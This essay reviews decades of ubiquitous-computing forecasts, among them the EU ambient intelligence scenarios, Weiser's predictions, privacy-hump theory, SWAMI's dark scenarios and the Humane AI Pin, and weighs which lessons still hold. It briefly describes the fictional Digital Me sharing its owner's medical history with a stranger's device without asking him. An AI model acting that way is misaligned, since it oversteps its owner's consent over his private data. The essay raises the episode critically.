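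The Nest thermostat fared better when Google ended support in October 2025 for its first two generations, the earliest of which had gone on sale in 2011. Owners could no longer control them from a phone, but the thermostats kept their schedules and people could still turn the dial. Edwards and Grinter had asked for this kind of graceful degradation, in which the rest of a system keeps working when one part is lost. A home agent could meet the same standard if the lights and heating worked without it and its owner could export its memory in a form that another agent could read.

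## Predictions that failed

Edwards and Grinter foresaw in 2001 that homes would need devices that keep working after a service fails. Many other forecasts from ubiquitous computing researchers were wrong, and the errors help show which of their conclusions deserve trust. A forecast can fail because the technology doesn't arrive, because people don't want it, because nobody can make money from it, or because of politics. The cause matters because someone who misjudged the progress of speech recognition may still have been right about how people behave when a machine overhears them.

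### The Digital Me and the scenarios for 2010

*Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) presents four stories, developed with 35 experts, to show what ambient intelligence might mean for ordinary people. The advisory group behind Europe's ambient intelligence programme wanted such an illustration. The report describes the stories as plausible futures and "not predictions". It is still fair to check them, because the report ranks them by how soon they could come true and proposes dates for the technologies. Officials also used them to attract companies to European research funding. CORDIS's *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6* also warns against misreading the stories, but then quotes a British funding adviser on making the report's "predictions become a reality".

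The most ambitious story is about Dimitrios, a 32-year-old employee of a food company. He wears a device called the Digital Me, or D-Me, which learns from his daily life and acts for him. During his coffee break, it answers minor calls in a copy of his voice. When his wife calls, it first tries to delay her, then classifies the call as urgent and alerts him. An older man nearby has left home without his heart medicine, and his own D-Me sends out a request for help. Dimitrios takes the same drug, so his device replies with a list of pharmacies and alternative drugs without giving his name. Dimitrios's wife had called about their son's homework on Egypt, and the D-Me finds an Egyptian girl for the boy to talk to, with live translation.

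| What the Digital Me did | When people could get something similar |
|---|---|
| Translated a live conversation | About 2015, with Skype's translator |
| Answered a call and asked what the caller wanted | 2018, with Google's Call Screen |
| Spoke in its owner's own voice | About 2023, when software could copy a voice from a short recording |
| Carried out varied tasks with other software | 2025 and 2026, with general agents such as OpenClaw |
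| Learned when its owner wanted help | 2026, in trials such as Coco's |
| Traded information with strangers' devices unasked | Not yet in ordinary use |

A skilled person could therefore assemble most of a Digital Me by 2026, about 16 years after the 2010 date in the title. The main thing missing in 2010 was software that could follow an ordinary conversation and make sensible decisions about it. Ducatel and colleagues partly knew this. They called the story "nearer term", but wrote in its technical notes that they didn't expect reliable speech recognition in everyday surroundings by 2010. They also rated the device's decision-making as very difficult, because it had to negotiate, infer and learn in many areas of life.

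They expected techniques for dialogue and negotiation to spread gradually, without a single breakthrough. Large language models were closer to a breakthrough, because one kind of system provided conversation, general knowledge and passable judgement about callers.

Jean-Claude Burgelman, who had helped to compile the scenarios, reviewed them shortly before 2010 in *Slow Food, Slow Growth….Slow Ict.The Environmental Intelligence Perspective*. He conceded that the scenarios would miss their target date and named two remaining obstacles: powering all the devices, and writing software that could anticipate what people do. He hoped that Web 2.0, the wave of websites whose users supplied the content, would soon remove the second obstacle. That took well over a decade, but Web 2.0 did help indirectly, since developers later trained language models on text from such sites.

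Burgelman also thought that almost nobody in 2001 had anticipated how much ordinary users would contribute, but Ducatel and colleagues had listed a business model in which very large communities provide information as a gift. Wikipedia had started a month before they published.

The scenario's details about people have held up better than its predicted date. Dimitrios described himself to the device at the start and meant to update the description, but never did. In the longer version of the story, his wife hates the D-Me, suspects him of living parallel lives and would rather reach him directly. His provider has also lost some of his data in a server crash. The CORDIS article describes the smoothly answered calls but mentions neither his wife's dislike nor the crash. The D-Me also uses his medical history to help a stranger without asking Dimitrios, though it withholds his name.

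Ducatel and colleagues expected the story of Carmen, a commuter, to take longer to come true than Dimitrios's, but much of it came true first. Carmen shares a stranger's car, pays automatically and collects her groceries from a locker, and drivers pay a toll to enter her city. This seemed to require new public habits and heavy investment in sensor networks. Smartphones, which people bought for other reasons, supplied much of the network. London introduced its congestion charge in 2003, and by 2014 apps offered rides shared with strangers.

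Politics slowed other predicted changes. In Carmen's city, a central system lowers every vehicle's top speed when pollution is high. The European Union has required speed assistants in all new cars since 2024, but drivers can override them. In another story, a business traveller called Maria walks through immigration without stopping while her wrist device handles the checks. Burgelman pointed out that nobody had predicted the preoccupation with security that followed the terrorist attacks in the United States and Europe. By 2004, the United States was fingerprinting many foreign visitors.

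### Weiser on devices, voice and calm

Weiser was better at predicting what engineers could build than how people would own it. In a 1992 talk, he planned for a hundred palm-sized computers per person in each office, scattered like sticky notes. On the same slide, he advised people to "always have one on you". People took up only the second suggestion. They carry one small computer everywhere and would object if a colleague picked it up and kept it. Weiser called the personal computer "the wrong idea" and thought an intimate one would be even worse, but the smartphone is both personal and intimate. *What next, Ubicomp?*, Abowd's 2012 assessment of the field, called the smartphone a "stark counterexample" to the forecast of disposable, impersonal devices.

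PARC had built shared devices, so the technology existed. People seem to have wanted a device that held their own messages, photos and money. Business reasons probably mattered as much, because somebody would have had to equip every room for shared tabs, whereas telephone companies already covered whole cities and billed each customer. Punie (2003) noted early, in *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life*, that smart homes had attracted little consumer interest in more than a decade, while mobile phones were one of the great consumer successes of the 1990s.

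Weiser's predicted numbers seem more accurate for devices without screens. Shops and warehouses use huge quantities of cheap radio tags, and nobody gets attached to a particular one.

His forecast about voice held for longer. He called the importance of voice recognition a myth and thought that voice "may help a little, sometimes", because people could say nothing to a computer that they couldn't type, and had to simplify their words either way. This fairly described spoken commands for roughly two decades. Smart speakers sold in large numbers from the mid-2010s, but people used them mostly for simple requests such as music and timers. His premise no longer holds with language models, because people can now talk to a machine in their own words. VisionClaw's wearers managed their e-mail this way.

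Weiser was wrong here because of technology, but he was less wrong about machines replying aloud, because listening is slow and the same wearers wanted a screen to check anything important.

The promise of calm technology failed for another reason, the lack of a business model. A company that earns money from attention has little reason to leave people alone. Rogers wrote in 2006 of an "enormous gap" between the dream of effortless living and what researchers had achieved, and blamed mainly the difficulty of artificial intelligence. But calm technology didn't depend on artificial intelligence, since the Dangling String needed only a motor and a network cable.

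In 2001, Ducatel and colleagues promised technology that would be unobtrusive and often invisible, but they also listed free services supported by advertising and customers' attention, a business model that conflicts with that promise. By 2018, Apple and Google were adding phone tools that showed people their screen time and let them limit it. Better AI models alone won't resolve the conflict, because an agent that understands its owner well can also interrupt them more effectively.

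### What the critics got wrong

Some of the field's critics erred in the opposite direction. General models have partly overturned Rogers's forecast that inference would succeed only in highly constrained settings, which she based on systems that modelled people as rational and predictable. She was more accurate about timing. She described interfaces that could accurately predict and deliver what people want as "a long way off", and that was true for at least 15 years.

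Hong and Landay (2004) wrote in *An Architecture for Privacy-Sensitive Ubiquitous Computing* that privacy "may be the greatest barrier" to the long-term success of ubiquitous computing. Privacy concerns have since shaped many products, but they did not stop people from buying smartphones, smart speakers or camera glasses.

Jason Hong, the first of those two authors, later helped explain why. In 2007 he and a colleague proposed that resistance to an intrusive technology follows a curve they called the "privacy hump". Worries are greatest early on, when nobody knows how people will use the technology and companies haven't shown what it is good for. The worries shrink to a manageable level if the benefits are real, the worst fears don't come true, and manners and laws adapt. Some technologies never get over the hump, such as the locator badges that nurses rejected more than once.

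Hong's *Privacy and Google Glass* gives two examples of how quickly attitudes can change. Leysia Palen studied people who were about to get their first mobile phone. Many said that calls in restaurants or while driving annoyed them, but within weeks many were making such calls themselves. In 2006, Facebook users protested when the company began to collect their friends' updates in one feed, but much of the criticism died down within months.

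Hong also proposed that a technology is likely to fail if the people who bear the privacy risks don't benefit in proportion. Google Glass fits this rule, but today's camera glasses fit it badly. Their sales have grown fast even though bystanders bear much of the risk and get no benefit. The rule seems to hold only when the people at risk can refuse the technology. Nurses could refuse as a group to wear a badge, but train passengers can't stop a stranger from buying camera glasses.

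The hump is also hard to test because it fits either outcome. If people accept a technology, they have crossed it, and if they reject it, they haven't. Hong and his colleague called it speculation and said they weren't sure how to gather evidence for or against it. Acceptance also doesn't prove that the worries were mistaken. In *Why is Privacy So Hard?*, Hong asks why companies still track people constantly on the web and on their phones after so much bad press. The critics were wrong that privacy concerns would stop adoption, but they may have been right about the harm.

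### The dark scenarios

Researchers in SWAMI, a European project of the mid-2000s, tried to predict the harm ubiquitous computing could do. According to *Dark scenarios* (2010), they read the existing, mostly cheerful scenarios, looked for problems those scenarios had neglected, and discussed threats with outside experts. They then wrote four stories and checked whether the technologies in each were probable and whether the press had already reported similar events.

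In the first story, Paul Sebastiani loses contact with his house while he is at work, and a message tells him to click on a link to get his home systems working again. Criminals made a large business of locking people out of their own computers in the 2010s, but they mostly attacked companies, hospitals and ordinary computers rather than smart homes. In 2016 two security researchers demonstrated such an attack on a smart thermostat. Paul's son also fools an iris scanner with a printed image of his father's eye. In 2017 German hackers fooled a Samsung phone's iris scanner with a photograph and a contact lens.

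His wife Maruja loses her composure for the rest of her presentation when an advertisement for a sex-related product appears on the big screen. Her company automatically turns the sound of its meetings into minutes. The advertisement was silent, so the minutes don't mention it, and her boss concludes that she came unprepared. She will probably lose her bonus. Software that writes minutes is now common, and a version that works only from audio would make the same omission.

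Other parts of the story were less accurate. In one, a gang reads a radio tag in a blouse, traces it to the buyer through a hacked shop database and burgles her flat. This has not become a familiar crime. The researchers also imagined spyware illegally collecting profiles for advertisers, but advertisers got much of what they wanted through terms that people had accepted.

These stories came closer to the truth than Dimitrios's partly because they assumed less advanced technology. No machine had to understand anyone, and criminals, advertisers and employers only had to act in their own interest with tools that nearly existed. The stories were also easier to get right, since the researchers gave no dates or probabilities, and some items on a long list of dangers will always come true. The record supports the researchers' judgement about motives more than their ability to foresee particular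 events.

### Had the vision failed or succeeded?

In 2006 Genevieve Bell and Paul Dourish offered an explanation for much of this record. They argued that ubiquitous computing researchers kept placing their achievements in a "proximate future", just around the corner. By their count, 47% of the 108 papers at the field's main conference from 2001 to 2004 did this. They thought the habit let researchers leave present problems to others and distracted them from the ubiquitous computing that already existed.

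Bell and Dourish's example was Singapore. The government introduced electronic road tolls in 1998, and drivers chose their routes by the prices on roadside displays. By the end of 2004, more than nine in ten people had a mobile phone, and they could call a taxi by texting a code for their location. None of this resembled Weiser's offices, and researchers paid it little attention.

Aylett and Quigley objected that the 47% has no baseline, because engineers in general like to write that something is about to matter. They checked 12 papers from a 2014 conference on human-computer interaction and found similar phrases in five, or 42%. The objection is good, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 19% and 68%. Nobody has shown that the habit was peculiar to ubiquitous computing, but it can do damage there even if other fields share it.

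Abowd concluded in 2012 that the vision had succeeded. Connected devices of many sizes, with different kinds of ownership, were everywhere. Almost any paper from the field's main conference could have appeared at another conference, so he thought ubiquitous computing should disappear as a specialty, as personal computing had. He argued that the field's success lay in how widely its ideas had spread.

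Aylett and Quigley mockingly compared ubiquitous computing to an invented colour, "flooble", which covers everything that isn't blue. They pointed out that Weiser had explicitly excluded a powerful computer that people carry around and stare at, so by his standard the phone was evidence of failure.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about which part of Weiser's forecast matters. Bell and Dourish also thought that ubiquitous computing had arrived in an unexpected form. Weiser was right that computers would multiply, shrink and connect, and wrong that people would stop noticing them. Abowd bases his verdict on the first part, which is about hardware. But the second part is what made the vision attractive, and counting devices can't show that it came true.

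Abowd's essay also suggests why some of the field's technical work spread and some didn't. Researchers had struggled to locate people indoors until a system called RADAR used the signal strength of Wi-Fi equipment already in buildings. Other researchers sensed activity around a home through its existing power lines and plumbing. Similarly, much of the new network in Carmen's city turned out to be people's phones. Forecasts that depended on installing new infrastructure everywhere tended to fail, even when each component worked.

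Technology companies still promise a proximate future. In *Technofutures in Stasis*, Sun-ha Hong (2021) argues that these companies and their admirers keep recycling old futures, such as the smart office, along with old assumptions about work and gender. Sal's clock from 1991 is another example. In 2022 and again in 2026, Amazon announced bedside alarms that sense their owner's sleep.

### The Humane AI Pin

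The AI Pin, which Humane discontinued in February 2025, repeated several of these errors. The device answered questions aloud and projected text onto the wearer's palm. Humane's founders, two former Apple employees, raised more than $200 million and presented the device as a way to spend less time looking at a phone, echoing the earlier promise of calm.

Reviewers in April 2024 found Humane's AI Pin slow, often wrong and prone to overheating. Besides the purchase price, owners paid $24 a month, and they still needed a phone for most things. Humane had hoped to ship 100,000 pins in the first year. By August, according to internal figures obtained by The Verge, it had shipped about 10,000, and customers had recently been returning more pins than they bought. HP later paid $116 million for much of the business.

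Some of these faults were temporary. A pin released in 2026 would answer better because models have become faster and more accurate, but its price and its duplication of the phone would remain. Camera glasses have avoided that problem because many people already wear glasses, and the Ray-Ban Meta pair still works as sunglasses when its assistant gets something wrong.

The failure of Humane's pin is weak evidence about whether people will accept continuous sensing, because the pin didn't sense continuously. Wearers touched it to start it, and a light showed when it was using its sensors. Humane took more care over feedback than many companies do, but the pin still failed because people found little use for it. Privacy concerns didn't cause the failure, since buyers who returned the pin had already accepted its camera and microphone.

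### How good was the evidence?

The field's studies deserve to be judged separately from its forecasts because the studies observed real people. Many had few participants, lasted a short time, or involved people who had built the system.

| Study | Who took part | How long |
|---|---|---|
| ParcTab at PARC | About 41 staff, including its developers | Everyday use, over many months |
| Active Badge at Olivetti | 32 staff | Two compulsory weeks, then optional |
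| Learning thermostat | 23 people in 19 homes that had bought one | Interviews, and diaries for three weeks in ten homes |
| Coco | Ten people | One week |
| VisionClaw, laboratory | 12 recruited participants | About 90 minutes each |
| VisionClaw, daily life | Four of its researchers | 5 to 19 active days each |

The people who described RAVE's success had helped to build it, so it counts as a study by insiders. Weiser saw such self-study as a strength of PARC, whose researchers deployed and used what they invented.

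The VisionClaw team gave three reasons for testing the agent on themselves. Some habits appear only after prolonged use. The agent needed access to e-mail, calendars and files, which would have been impractical to set up for outsiders in a short study. And they preferred to keep the privacy risks of constant recording within the team. These are good reasons, and any company testing an ambient agent will face the same difficulties.

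Self-study still distorts the results. The four wearers saved conference posters, looked up colleagues' citations and edited papers by voice, so the uses they recorded partly reflect what academics do. They also knew how to repair the agent. The laboratory participants were closer to ordinary users, but nine of the 12 were men, their average age was about 28, and they were very familiar with AI assistants.

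System builders are more credible when they report problems than when they report success. Dourish had reasons to describe RAVE favourably, so his statement that people accepted it more readily once they had control needs outside support. The EuroPARC researchers had no such reason to report that their colleagues forgot who could see them, nor did the VisionClaw team to admit that they couldn't tell a running task from a failed one.

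Similarly, a small study can show that a problem exists but can't show that one doesn't. If a problem affects one person in five, the chance that it affects none of four participants is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the chance that it affects none of 12 is 0.8¹², or 7%. A small study is also a poor guide to preferences, because a few unusual people can reverse an average.

Short trials can make a system look too good because it is new, as with the owner who liked his learning thermostat in February and wanted to uninstall it in August. They can also make a system look worse than it would after longer use. Palen's phone buyers disapproved of habits they soon adopted, and VisionClaw became more useful as its memory grew. Palen's study suggests a partial remedy, since people whose friends or colleagues already had mobile phones predicted their own behaviour better. Researchers could give more weight to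 participants who have lived near a technology than to those imagining it for the first time.

### Which kinds of lesson to trust

Statements about what machines cannot do deserve the least confidence. Rogers's forecast about inference and Weiser's about voice described the systems of their time well but became outdated when those systems changed. Advice based on such statements has to be retested with current models.

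Predictions about what people will buy or refuse are not much more reliable. Some researchers wrongly expected people to share their small computers, and others wrongly expected privacy worries to keep people from buying them. Surveys, demonstrations and small differences between average ratings, such as VisionClaw's scores for the feeling of control, are also weak evidence of what people will buy. Forecasts that a considerate design will spread because it is considerate are doubtful too. Calm technology was attractive and often cheap to build, but companies found it more profitable to compete for attention.

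Other lessons from this research still hold because they didn't depend on when a technology would arrive or whether people would buy it. People forget about a camera that has been on for weeks. They can't object to recording they haven't noticed, and they find it hard to correct a machine whose reasons they can't see. Researchers observed these problems in their own offices, often as failings of systems they had built, and later studies of thermostats, speakers and glasses found similar ones. Bellotti and Sellen's questions about feedback and control also remain useful for examining a design, even where forecasts of what people would buy were wrong.

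Findings about manners fall between the two groups. The phone buyers Palen studied changed their view of what was rude within weeks, so judgements from 1993 about acceptable behaviour in an office, or from 2013 about wearing smart glasses in a bar, may no longer hold. But people still can't tell by looking at a stranger's glasses what the device will store, even if wearing them has become more acceptable.
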